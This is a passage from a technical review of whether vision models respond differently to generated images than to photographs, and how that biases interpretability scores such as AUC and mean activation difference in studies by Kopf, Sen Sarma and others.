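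That is worse than guessing. In one of their analyses of CNNSpot, the AUC was 0.094, meaning that the probe gave the photograph a higher score than the generated image in about nine out of ten pairs. A likely reason is that the probe had learned to treat polish as a sign of generation, while many GAN images are small and visibly flawed.

To compare the directions themselves, they trained one probe on each dataset in the shared space and calculated

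similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of weights and Σ is the covariance of the features. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same images. It was −0.207, so the probes slightly disagreed about which images looked generated. The exact value is uncertain because CNNSpot is so easy to separate that many different directions would do it.

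GANs differ greatly from the diffusion models that interpretability researchers use, but probes can also fail to transfer between diffusion datasets. Like SynthCLIC, SynthBuster+ pairs photographs with images generated from their descriptions. It includes all four of SynthCLIC's generators, but its photographs and descriptions are different. A probe trained on SynthBuster+ scored 1.00 on that dataset's test set but only 0.61 on SynthCLIC. It scored 0.58 on SynthCLIC's images from one of the FLUX.1 models, although it had trained on that model's output. The direction a probe finds therefore depends heavily on which photographs it has to separate from the generated images.

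A probe trained on all three datasets scored 0.87 on SynthCLIC, 0.98 on SynthBuster+ and 0.88 on CNNSpot, so a single direction can work fairly well on all of them. This could happen even if the datasets don't share one "synthetic" signature. If the three sets of generated images shifted the features in three unrelated directions, a probe pointing between those directions would still give higher scores to generated images in every set.

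Newer encoders transfer better. Zhou and colleagues trained probes only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on four collections of images from the web. Average accuracy was 94.0% with DINOv3 and 63.6% with its predecessor, DINOv2. The training images came from GenImage, which has mismatched file formats, and one of the test collections was Chameleon, whose photographs are 500 pixels wide. But the DINOv3 probe was less accurate on Chameleon than on each of the other three collections, so image width can't explain the high average. DINOv3 may well come closer than CLIP to having a common direction.

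Features that separate generated images from real ones more clearly don't always transfer better. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), Perception Encoder separated the two more clearly than DINOv3, but its probe transferred worse, with an average of 84.8% against 94.3% for DINOv3.

These failures mean that a researcher testing a unit in CLIP can't estimate one "synthetic" shift and subtract it from every later result, because the shift changes with the generator and the photographs.

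### Whether the features carry generator traces

The cue results suggest that CLIP's features reflect photographic style, but the features could also reflect the faint traces that generators leave in pixels. In *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, an early test of this, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on CLIP features from caption-matched pairs and compared it with a forensic detector that relies on low-level traces.

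They shrank images from three versions of Stable Diffusion to a quarter of their size, which removed the traces. They also added traces to photographs by passing the photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoders. The table gives the range of AUCs over the three versions.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Traces removed from generated images | Traces added to photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic | 1.00 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.68–0.80 |
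| CLIP features | 0.87–0.94 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.81–0.94 |

The forensic detector's performance fell below chance when the traces disappeared, while the CLIP detector's fell by about 0.07. Cozzolino and colleagues concluded that CLIP features are "largely independent" of low-level traces. The result is good evidence that their detector mostly used other information, but weaker evidence about the features, because a detector may ignore information that the features contain.

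*Déjà-VAE* shows that a vision model's features can contain an autoencoder's trace that a probe has not learned to use. It tested probes on DINOv3 with photographs that had passed through an autoencoder. Probes trained on ordinary generated images flagged only 15–25% of these copies. Probes trained on the copies themselves flagged 50% using the final layer and 98% using layers 8 to 18, in the middle of the network.

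The paper also measures the trace without training a probe, by passing an image through an autoencoder and calculating how far DINOv3's features move. The features move a long way for a photograph but hardly at all for an image that came from the autoencoder's own decoder. With a threshold that flags 5% of photographs, this method caught 94–100% of generated images when it used the generator's exact decoder, but only 7–42% when it used a nearly identical version. Activations in the middle of a vision model can evidently depend on very small differences in how an image was decoded.

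These tests used crops of at most 256 pixels at the images' original resolution. Resizing an image once and resaving it as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered detection by 19 to 27 percentage points. The trace is therefore most likely to affect tests of middle-layer units that use small images or crops.

### How much a single unit must shift

An AUC of 0.921 suggests a big difference, but the probe adds up 1,024 features, and each one may contribute very little. To see how little, assume that:

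- each feature follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for photographs and generated images;
- the features vary independently of each other;
- generated images shift every feature by the same amount, d standard deviations.

The best probe then gives every feature a weight of the same size. Adding n features multiplies the gap between the two averages by n, but multiplies the spread by only √n, because independent variations partly cancel. The gap in the total score, measured in standard deviations, is

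D = n · d / √n = √n · d

For two normal distributions with equal spread,

AUC = Φ(D / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.921 requires D ≈ 2.0. The square root of 1,024 is 32, so

d ≈ 2.0 / 32 ≈ 0.06

If a unit's activation on photographs has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, its average on generated images would be about 5.12. Kopf and colleagues used fifty pictures to test a description, and the average of fifty activations from this unit would have a random error of about 0.28. That is more than twice the shift of 0.12, so their test would not detect the shift.

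The answer changes if only a few units carry the signal. With independent features, the squared shifts add up to the squared total:

D² = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²

The table divides the same total among different numbers of units. Its last column applies the top-1% threshold that Ji and colleagues use.

| Units sharing the signal | Shift in each, in standard deviations | AUC of one such unit | Generated images past the top-1% threshold |
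|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |

The probe's AUC is the same in every row, even though a researcher could safely ignore the shift in the top row and the shift in the bottom row would invalidate any test of the one unit it affects. The other 1,023 units in the bottom row would be unaffected.

Independence matters even more than it may seem. Suppose that every pair of features has a correlation of just 0.1, and that generated images raise all the features together. The shared variation no longer cancels, and the total becomes

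D = d · √(n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)))

Reaching D = 2.0 then takes a shift of 0.63 in each of the 1,024 units, ten times the earlier figure. Other patterns of correlation would require smaller shifts. The value of 0.06 therefore illustrates how small the shifts could be, but it is not an estimate of their size in CLIP.

Whatever the correlations between units, no single unit can separate the images better than the best probe, because a probe can put all its weight on one unit. Under the normal assumption, an AUC of 0.921 for the best probe is consistent with a shift of zero to about 2.0 standard deviations in any particular unit. A successful detector therefore shows that a layer contains information about where an image came from, but not that a particular unit's response is distorted.

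A failed detector would be more informative. If even the best probe for a set of images did no better than guessing, every unit in the layer would have the same average on both kinds of image. But the probe would have to be trained on the same kind of images it was tested on, since probes trained on other images missed most of the autoencoder copies.

### Searching for the units that carry the signal

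Dou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DNA*, looked for individual units that respond to an image's origin. They fitted a probe to each layer of frozen models, including CLIP, and scored each unit by multiplying its average activation, its weight in the probe, and the sensitivity of the probe's error to the unit. They kept the highest-scoring units, up to the point where the ranked scores levelled off.

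Switching off these units reduced a CLIP detector's accuracy from 93.1% to 65.1%. Switching off random units reduced it only to 91.1%, and random units with similarly large activations to 92.0%. Switching off the same units as in the first test also reduced accuracy on images from Midjourney, a generator outside the training data, from 81.6% to 59.3%.

The method selects units with large weights in a probe, and removing those units is bound to damage a detector that depends on them. This partly guarantees the result, so it is weaker evidence for a few specialised units than it appears. Comparing detectors built from different sets of units is fairer. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector built from the chosen units had an accuracy of 98.4%, and one built from a random set that excluded all of them had an accuracy of 89.25%. The second result shows that many other units also carry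 information useful for detection, although Dou and colleagues conclude that this information is confined to the chosen units.

Layer depth made a larger difference. In a 24-layer model, detectors built from layers 12 to 18 reached 98.4%, compared with 62.1% for layers 1 to 6 and 86.2% for layers 19 to 24. This fits the *Déjà-VAE* result that the autoencoder trace is clearest in middle layers. However, part of the signal may come from compression, because many of these tests used GenImage.

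Dou and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's photographs. A detector built from its units reached an average precision of 95.4%, so a network's units can distinguish generated images from photographs even if it wasn't trained on generated images. Exposure to them may still help, as Zhou and colleagues argue, but *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a review, points out that training on both kinds of image might instead pull similar photographs and generated images closer together in a model's features.

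In *Forensic Reserve*, Li, John and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of units instead of single ones. They converted the activations in each layer of DINOv3 into statistically independent components, each with a standard deviation of 1, and measured the gap between each component's average on real images and its average on generated images. This gap is close to a mean activation difference, and the squared gaps add up to the squared total separation, as in the calculation above.

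They kept the 1% of components with the largest gaps, which came from most of the network's layers, and trained a small add-on that could change the activations only along those components. This add-on raised a detector's accuracy from 68.9% to 93.4%. An add-on limited to other components chosen at random in the same places still reached 89.5%, so the selected components carry more of the signal than others, but again not all of it. Each component mixes many units, so small shifts in those units can add up to a large gap in the component.

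Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for such features. They represent a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) applies one to a deepfake detector. A network trained to detect fakes should have features that respond to them, so finding such features there would be weak evidence that a general vision model has them too.

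The shift seems to be large for paintings. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of images varies most, without using their labels. Paintings by people and by generators partly separated along the first two directions. Whether a painting was made by a person or a generator was therefore related to some of the largest variation in the features, which would be unlikely if each feature shifted only slightly and independently of the others.

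The separation survived conversion to greyscale, cropping and heavy shrinking, so it can't depend only on the finest detail. But one of the main comparisons was between paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington and paintings generated from 73 prompts. The two sets can easily differ in subject and style, and a probe or a principal component would pick up those differences as readily as any traces of the generators.

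## Comparing class units on generated and real images of the same class

Even if a detector can identify generated images, its success doesn't show how much any particular unit's response shifts, so researchers also need to measure units directly. A classifier's output units are the easiest to start with because each has a known class, and a researcher can compare its activations on photographs and generated images of that class. Kopf and colleagues did this as one of several checks on their method of using generated images to test descriptions of units.

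### Choosing a generator and a prompt

They first looked for the generator and prompt whose images most resembled photographs. The generators were SDXL and Stable Cascade, another open text-to-image model. For each of 50 random ImageNet classes, they generated 50 images with every combination of generator and prompt. They then measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP features of the generated images and those of photographs of the same class. A value of 1 means the two feature vectors point in the same direction.

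| Prompt | SDXL | Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.69 |

They chose SDXL with the close-up prompt. The standard deviations are about 0.08, so by this measure the choice among the four prompts without "painting" makes little difference.

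A mug generated with the painting prompt differs from a photographed one in texture, colour and edges, yet it scores only 0.08 lower on CLIP similarity. The score evidently depends mostly on the subject. It can be used to check that the generator drew a mug, but not that a vision unit would respond to the mug as it would to a photographed one. LPIPS, a distance measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, separated the prompts even less. With SDXL it was 0.73 for paintings and 0.72 for every other prompt.

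The generated images were also much more similar to one another than to the photographs, with an average similarity of 0.89 between two SDXL close-ups of the same class. Kopf and colleagues don't report this figure for pairs of photographs, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.72 and 1 comes from ordinary variation among mugs.

### The activation comparison

In their main check, Kopf and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers: three convolutional networks (ResNet18, DenseNet161 and GoogLeNet) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). For each classifier, they picked 50 output units at random, generated 50 images of each unit's class, and calculated the difference in mean activation between those images and photographs of the class.

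In all four models the median difference was slightly above zero, so the typical unit responded a little more to generated images, but zero lay within one standard deviation. ResNet18's "coffee mug" unit also responded slightly more to generated images, though its distributions for the two kinds of image overlapped heavily. Kopf and colleagues concluded that the models respond similarly to both.

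"Within one standard deviation" is a lenient standard, because the standard deviation measures how much the classes differ from one another, not whether they share a shift. If the differences were normally distributed with an average one standard deviation above zero, the result would still just meet the standard, although 84% of the units would respond more to generated images. With 50 units, the average has a standard error of 1/√50, or about 0.14 standard deviations, so even a fairly small shared shift would be hard to attribute to chance.

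Overlap is also a lenient test, because a unit's histograms for generated and real images can look alike even when its average responses to them differ. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation share 80% of their area when their means are half a standard deviation apart, and 62% when they are a full standard deviation apart.

The cause of the small upward shift is also uncertain, because the generated and real images were not matched one to one. The shift could come from the close-up framing of the generated mugs, from guidance, or from a trace left by the generator. Measuring the classifier's accuracy wouldn't identify the cause, since raising every output by the same amount leaves the predicted label unchanged.

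### How a shift inflates the scores

A small shift matters more when researchers use generated images to test descriptions of units. Both the AUC and the mean activation difference then compare generated images with control photographs, so neither can separate the effect of an image's content from the effect of whether it was generated.

If a unit responded only to whether an image was synthetic, with activations d standard deviations higher on generated images, its mean activation difference would be d for every description. If both sets of activations were normal with equal spread, the formula used for the linear probe would give an AUC of Φ(d / √2), which is 0.64 when d = 0.5 and 0.76 when d = 1. The descriptions "coffee mug", "tractor" and "white areas" would all get the same scores, though none of them describes what the unit responds to.

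For a unit that also responds to the described content, the two effects add up. The table gives the AUC for several combinations.

| Response to content, in standard deviations | No synthetic shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shift most affects the AUC of wrong and mediocre descriptions. A very good description already has an AUC close to the maximum, so the shift barely changes it.

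The assumption of equal spread probably makes these figures too low. Generated images from one prompt resemble one another, so their activations probably vary less than those of photographs from a thousand different classes. With half the spread, the figures in the first row would rise to 0.67 and 0.81.

The error reverses when photographs are the positive examples. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests whether the "ox" outputs of two classifiers respond to things that often accompany oxen. It compares photographs of oxen with Stable Diffusion images of savanna, carts and people but no ox. For the prompt that combined all three, the AUC fell below 0.9 in both networks, which suggests that they partly rely on the surroundings. But the AUC would also fall if generated images raised the "ox" output whatever they showed, so the test could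 exaggerate this reliance. Comparing prompts is safer, because a constant shift in each network caused by the images being generated can't explain a change that depends on the scenery. When palm trees replaced the savanna, one network reacted much more than the other.

### Random descriptions as a control

Wrong descriptions can reveal a general shift. If generated images raise a unit's activation whatever they show, randomly chosen descriptions will score above 0.5. Kopf and colleagues tested 50 output units, each with its correct class name and a randomly chosen one. They then repeated the test after removing photographs of the unit's own class from the control set.

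| Model | Correct name, AUC | Random name, AUC | Random name in the repeat, AUC | Correct name, mean difference | Random name, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Without any shift, the expected value is 0.5, because scoring photographs of every class in turn and averaging the results would amount to comparing the control set with itself. The random names came close to 0.5 in all four models. Their standard deviation was about 0.22, so an average over 50 units has a standard error of about 0.03. A general upward shift of half a standard deviation would have produced 0.64, several standard errors above any value in the table.

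The rise from 0.44 to 0.52 in DenseNet161 probably comes from drawing new random names. One class makes up only a thousandth of the control set, so removing it could change the AUC by no more than about 0.001.

An upward shift could remain hidden. A guided picture of a teapot may be so clearly a teapot that it lowers the "coffee mug" output more than a photograph of a teapot would. That drop could cancel a rise caused by the picture's synthetic origin, leaving the average near 0.5.

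The averages also reveal little about individual units. With a spread of about 0.22, a unit that scores 0.64 on a random name is not unusual. Much of that spread is expected, because a mug unit should respond more to teapots than to tractors, but some of it could come from units that are sensitive to generated images. Testing each unit on one random name can't separate these two causes, but testing one unit on 50 unrelated names would. If the spread comes mainly from the names, the unit's average would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to detect a shift of half a standard deviation.

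The correct names did not work for every unit. ResNet18's AUC scores for them averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Since no AUC can exceed 1, at least one of the 50 units must have scored below about 0.7. An ambiguous name is a likely reason. ImageNet has separate "crane" classes for the bird and the lifting machine, and a generator given only the word may draw the wrong one. The random seed made almost no difference in a separate test of six classes with ten seeds each, where every class had an average AUC above 0.99.

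### Why class outputs are a favourable case

Training pushes a class output to respond to its class regardless of everything else, including lighting, background and image quality, so it should be unusually insensitive to whether an image is generated or real. A unit in the middle of the network isn't trained toward such a target, and later layers may use its response to fine texture or colour. Comparing class outputs therefore can't establish that hidden units respond equally to both kinds of image.

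Researchers nevertheless use the scores mainly on hidden units. Kopf and colleagues applied them to the second-to-last layers of six networks to compare methods that automatically describe units. INVERT, which picks labels from an annotated dataset, had average AUCs of 0.73 to 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose from a long list of words, had 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN, which writes captions for the image regions that most excite a unit, had 0.44 to 0.65.

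MILAN's failed descriptions can serve as a rough control for hidden units. Many were as vague as "nothing" or "similar patterns", so they resemble random descriptions. If generated images strongly raised hidden activations in general, even these descriptions would have scored well. MILAN's highest average was 0.65, which would imply a shift of about 0.54 standard deviations if it were due entirely to the images being synthetic. Its average in ResNet50 was 0.44, which shows no upward shift. But the descriptions weren't random, and some may have been partly right. Upward and downward shifts can also cancel out in an average, and Sen Sarma and colleagues found lower activations on generated images in hidden units.

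A constant shift has less effect on comparisons between two descriptions of the same unit, because it raises the mean activation difference of both by the same amount. The ranking of INVERT above MILAN is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that a description with an AUC of 0.7 is moderately good.

The choice of control photographs can add another difference between the generated and real images. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of hidden channels in ImageNet classifiers, but took their 500 control photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A generated picture of a single object differs from a photograph of a busy street in composition as well as origin, and either difference could raise the AUC.

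### Later criticism of the scores

Later work has mostly reused the scores rather than repeating the activation comparison, but some of it shows how far a good score on generated images can be trusted. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, objected to the scoring formulas. They randomly deleted half of the correct concept's labels from a set of labelled images. A sound score should then fall, because the remaining labels describe only part of what activates the unit. CoSy's AUC fell noticeably for only 53% of units and the mean activation difference for 60%, while the correlation between labels and activations fell for 99%.

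The cause is the size of the control set. The remaining labelled images still excite the unit as strongly as before, and the images that lost their labels are far outnumbered by the thousands of others in the control set. For a unit that responds to all mugs, "white coffee mug" could therefore score as well as "coffee mug". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated images always create this problem. The prompt labels only the new pictures, so any mugs in the control photographs count as images without mugs.

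This criticism would hold even if units responded identically to generated images and photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues provide evidence on both problems because they also scored their labels on photographs. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to estimate how well a label fitted each photograph in a dataset, then correlated those estimates with the unit's activations. The table compares the best label from their starting list with the labels they found after searching with generated images. The final AUC and mean difference in every row are based on images generated by SDXL.

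| How they chose the label | AUC | Mean activation difference | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Search with FLUX.1 images | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| Search with SDXL images | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |

Searching with SDXL raised the mean activation difference by 0.70 but barely changed the correlation on photographs. In three of the six networks, the starting list did better on photographs. The gain was about 0.30 smaller when FLUX.1 guided the search instead, so part of it seems to depend on using the same generator for the search and the test. The remaining 0.40 could reflect better labels, traits that both generators share, or the formulas' preference for narrow concepts.

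The generator also affected how strongly units responded. In 100 hidden units of a ResNet50 trained on scenes, the best concepts drawn by SDXL produced significantly higher activations than the best ones drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5, while SDXL and FLUX.1 did not differ significantly. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 1.5's images as more photorealistic and those from SDXL and FLUX.1 as more stylised. That style could explain the stronger response, but newer generators may also follow prompts better.

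Bouanani and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of description methods depends on the test. Their own method had the highest or joint highest AUC on generated images. On photographs, Linear Explanations came first, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.24 for theirs when all methods chose from the same basic vocabulary. They attribute this to Linear Explanations fitting the full range of activations, which makes it close to the correlation test by design. The reversal therefore isn't clear evidence that units respond differently to generated images.

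Human raters can replace both the generator and SigLIP. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether descriptions of hidden units matched images from a dataset. Evaluating each description took 180 images with three raters per image and cost about $2.20, and the expected error in the estimated correlation was still 20–25%. Rare concepts require more images, so this approach is hardest to use for descriptions like "small round whiskers", where researchers have the most reason to generate images.

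## Comparing hidden units on matched scenes

Sen Sarma and colleagues tested hidden units directly by pairing each photograph with a generated image that had the same list of objects. The units usually responded less to the generated image, whereas the class outputs that Kopf and colleagues tested had responded slightly more to generated images.

### The network and the labels of its units

The main experiment used InceptionV3, a convolutional classifier trained to sort photographs from the SUN2012 collection into ten kinds of scene. Five are indoors, such as bathrooms and kitchens, and five are outdoors: building facades, highways, snowy mountains, skyscrapers and streets. The last hidden layer has 64 units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the features below it, or zero if the sum is negative. Sen Sarma and colleagues recorded all 64 activations for 793 test photographs.

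The researchers labelled the units with a method from *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024). The method uses the SUN2012 dataset, which lists the objects in each photograph. For each unit, a program takes the photographs that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activate it to 20% or less. It then looks for a concept, such as "skyscraper", that fits the object lists of the first group but not those of the second. The researchers then download pictures of that concept from Google and confirm the label if at least 80% of them activate the unit.

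This confirmed labels for 25 of the 64 units. An earlier study, *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026), had confirmed 32 with the same architecture and photographs. Retraining changed some labels completely. Unit 58 went from "snowy mountain" to "desk", so a label applies only to one trained copy of the network.

A confirmed label is also weaker evidence than it appears from the 80% figures. Unit 0, labelled "snowy mountain", had a median activation of 7.05 on pictures of snowy mountains and 0.25 on other pictures, yet 54% of the other pictures counted as activating it. The cut-off for this check must have been 0.25 or lower, far below 80% of the maximum. The unit responds much more strongly to snowy mountains, but it also responds weakly to many other things.

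### Two kinds of partner

Each photograph had two generated counterparts. For the text-guided one, SDXL received the prompt "A realistic photo of a [scene] interior", descriptions of lighting and sharpness, and the photograph's list of objects. The resulting image should contain the same objects as the photograph, but their arrangement, the camera angle and anything not on the list can differ.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the image-guided partner starting from the photograph itself. This keeps the scene's layout, so the content should match much more closely.

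The text-guided prompt for SDXL included the word "interior" for every scene, even outdoor ones such as highways and snowy mountains. More than half of the confirmed labels, including "cars", "bridge" and several cases of "skyscraper", name things found outdoors.

### The paired test and its effect size

A toilet unit responds more to bathrooms than to streets, in both photographs and generated images. A paired test removes this variation between scenes by comparing each photograph only with its matching generated image. Sen Sarma and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts the generated image's value from the photograph's, drops differences of exactly zero, and ranks the rest by absolute size. It then sums the ranks of the positive differences, R₊, and those of the negative ones, R₋. If the unit's responses to photographs and generated images don't differ systematically,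 the two sums should be about equal.

The rank-biserial effect size expresses the imbalance between them:

r = (R₊ − R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

Suppose five pairs have differences of 3, 2, 1.5, −1 and −0.5. Their ranks by absolute size are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so R₊ is 12, R₋ is 3, and r = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. r is 0 when the two rank sums are equal and 1 when the photograph never had the lower value.

The photograph won three of the five pairs and lost two, so counting wins gives a smaller number, 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2. The effect sizes that Sen Sarma and colleagues reported for numbers of active units match this simpler calculation, while those they reported for activations give larger differences more weight. The two sets of effect sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

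### Lower activations on generated scenes

The most useful test compares activations of confirmed units whose concept appears in the photograph's list of objects. For example, a toilet unit is tested on every bathroom whose list includes a toilet. The photograph activated the unit more in 65.7% of 890 comparisons with text-guided partners (r = 0.423) and in 74.0% of 885 comparisons with image-guided partners (r = 0.664).

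The median gaps were 0.70 and 1.04. These are large, since the confirmed units had median activations of about 1 to 7 on web pictures of their own concepts.

Sen Sarma and colleagues also averaged each unit's activation over all the pairs. They call a unit suppressed if its average was lower on generated images, however small the drop. Text-guided partners suppressed 42 of the 64 units, and image-guided partners suppressed 53. Chance would suppress about 32, so the excess is modest in the text-guided case. The smallest drop in the image-guided case was 0.003, which is negligible in practice.

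Another test counted how many units passed 80% of their maximum on each image. The photograph had the higher count in 60.0% of text-guided pairs and 68.1% of image-guided pairs, but only among pairs whose counts differed. About half of all pairs tied, and the test discards ties. With them included, the results look less dramatic:

| Partner | Photograph had more | Tie | Generated image had more |
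|---|---|---|---|
| Text-guided | 30% | 49% | 20% |
| Image-guided | 30% | 56% | 14% |

The reported median difference of one unit also applies only to pairs that differed. Over all pairs, the median difference is zero.

The activation comparisons also drop any case in which either image left the unit completely inactive. This excludes the strongest suppression, where a generated image silences a unit that the photograph activated. A control that used slightly blurred copies in place of the generated partners kept 967 comparisons for the same photographs and units, so text-guided partners must have silenced a unit at least 77 times, and image-guided partners at least 82 times. Adding these cases would raise the text-guided share from 65.7% to about 68% and the image-guided share from 74.0% to about 76%. However, the filter also dropped an unknown number of cases in which only the generated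 image activated the unit, and adding those would lower both shares.

The labels also create a small bias, because the labelling program chose each concept to fit the units' activations on the same test photographs that the comparison used. A label can therefore fit chance features of those photographs that the generated images don't share. The check with Google images limits this problem, because a label that fitted only by chance would probably have failed it.

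### Selecting strong responses guarantees a drop

Two other tests gave far more striking numbers, but most of the effect comes from their design. One takes the units that passed 80% of their maximum on the photograph and counts how many also pass on the matching generated image. If three units pass on the photograph, the generated image can only score from 0 to 3, so it can never score higher than the photograph.

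Once the ties are gone, the photograph must therefore win every remaining pair. Sen Sarma and colleagues report a proportion and an effect size of 1.000 for both kinds of partner. They got the same values when they replaced the generated images with compressed or blurred copies of the photographs, so the tiny p-values, such as 10⁻⁵³, are not evidence that generated images are special.

The other test takes confirmed units that passed the threshold on the photograph and compares their activations on the photograph and the matched generated image. The activation was larger on the photograph in 95.9% of comparisons with text-guided images and 92.4% of those with image-guided ones. A generated image could in principle produce the larger activation, but regression to the mean makes this unlikely because the units were selected for passing the threshold on the photograph.

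Suppose a unit responds to photographs and generated images in exactly the same way. Four kitchen photographs give activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 because of incidental differences in framing and light. The generated image paired with each photograph has its own framing and light, so it is equally likely to give 1, 3, 5 or 7.

| Photograph's activation | Partner's average activation | Average drop |
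|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |

The average drop across all four photographs is zero. If we keep only photographs that reach 80% of the maximum response, or 5.6, only the one with a response of 7 remains. Its generated partner produces a weaker response in three cases out of four and an equal response in the other. The average drop is then 3, even though the unit doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of image. Selecting the strongest generated images instead would make responses to the photographs look suppressed by the same amount.

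Real partners show similar scenes, so their activations should be correlated. If both kinds of image have the same mean μ and the same spread, and the relation between partners is linear with correlation ρ, then a photograph with activation x has a partner whose expected activation is

μ + ρ(x − μ)

If a unit with a mean activation of 1 reaches 6 on a selected photograph and ρ = 0.4, its expected activation on the partner is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, a drop of 3. The median drops in the experiment were 2.54 and 2.22, so selection alone could produce drops of that size.

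The missing control is a second photograph of a similar scene. A researcher could match each photographed kitchen with another that has nearly the same objects, then repeat every test. This would show how often any new picture fails to reproduce a strong response. Such failures may be common, because only about 1.3% of all unit-photograph pairs pass the 80% threshold. The existing data would also allow a reverse test, which selects units by their responses to the generated images and checks whether the photographs then seem to suppress them.

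### Could the partners simply be worse pictures?

A generated image may activate units less because it is blurry or damaged. Sen Sarma and colleagues tested this by comparing each photograph with three degraded copies: a JPEG at quality 70, a mildly blurred copy and a moderately blurred one. The last column of the table shows the share of strong activations on photographs that also passed the threshold on the other image. The blur figures in that column are estimates from the reported confidence intervals.

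| Image compared with the photograph | Photograph higher, matching concept | Effect size | Suppressed units, of 64 | Strong activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-guided partner | 65.7% | 0.423 | 42 | 7% |
| Image-guided partner | 74.0% | 0.664 | 53 | 20% |
| JPEG copy | 47.8% | −0.069 | 12 | 60% |
| Mildly blurred copy | 50.8% | 0.034 | 22 | about 55% |
| Moderately blurred copy | 57.1% | 0.205 | 37 | about 43% |

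JPEG compression and mild blur didn't reproduce the drop in activations in the concept comparison, which doesn't select for strong responses. If anything, compression slightly raised activations. Light degradation of these kinds therefore doesn't explain the main result.

In the last column, even a JPEG copy lost 40% of the strong activations, because the threshold is so close to the maximum that a small change can push a response below it. The generated partners lost far more, but a JPEG copy can't substitute for a second photograph. It keeps the original's framing and light, so its responses show very little regression to the mean.

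Moderate blur lowered activations in the unselected tests. Its effect on the count of active units was about the same as that of text-guided generation. Among pairs whose counts differed, the photograph had the higher count in 60.6% of blurred pairs and 60.0% of text-guided pairs. Sen Sarma and colleagues cite smaller p-values to argue that generation has the stronger effect. But p-values also depend on the number of pairs, and the text-guided test had 402 pairs without ties while the blur test had 302. The effect sizes were 0.199 for generation and 0.212 for blur.

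Degradation is a particular concern for the image-guided partners, in which Sen Sarma and colleagues found visible distortion, especially when the original photograph had a low resolution. The distortion may explain why these partners lowered activations more than the text-guided ones did, even though they kept the photograph's layout. Passing the photographs through the autoencoder without denoising would have separated the decoder's changes from the other changes.

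### Repeats with another network, dataset and generator

Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet50V2, another convolutional classifier, and 1,370 photographs from ADE20K, a second collection of scenes with lists of objects. They used Stable Diffusion again and then FLUX.1. The table gives the results of the concept comparison.

| Network and photographs | Generator | Text-guided: photograph higher, effect size | Image-guided: photograph higher, effect size | Suppressed units, text-guided / image-guided |
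|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | Stable Diffusion | 65.7%, 0.423 | 74.0%, 0.664 | 42 / 53 |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | Stable Diffusion | 71.8%, 0.568 | 53.6%, 0.186 | 38 / 37 |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | FLUX.1 | 69.2%, 0.523 | 57.2%, 0.211 | 34 / 31 |

The drop appears in every row, so it doesn't depend on one network or generator. The lower counts of suppressed units in the repeats understate the effect. In the ADE20K network that Dalal and colleagues labelled, 14 of the 64 units never activated, so their responses couldn't drop. The repeat seems to use that network, since its 20 confirmed units have the same numbers. If so, about 25 of the other 50 units would be expected to respond less by chance, and all four counts are above that.

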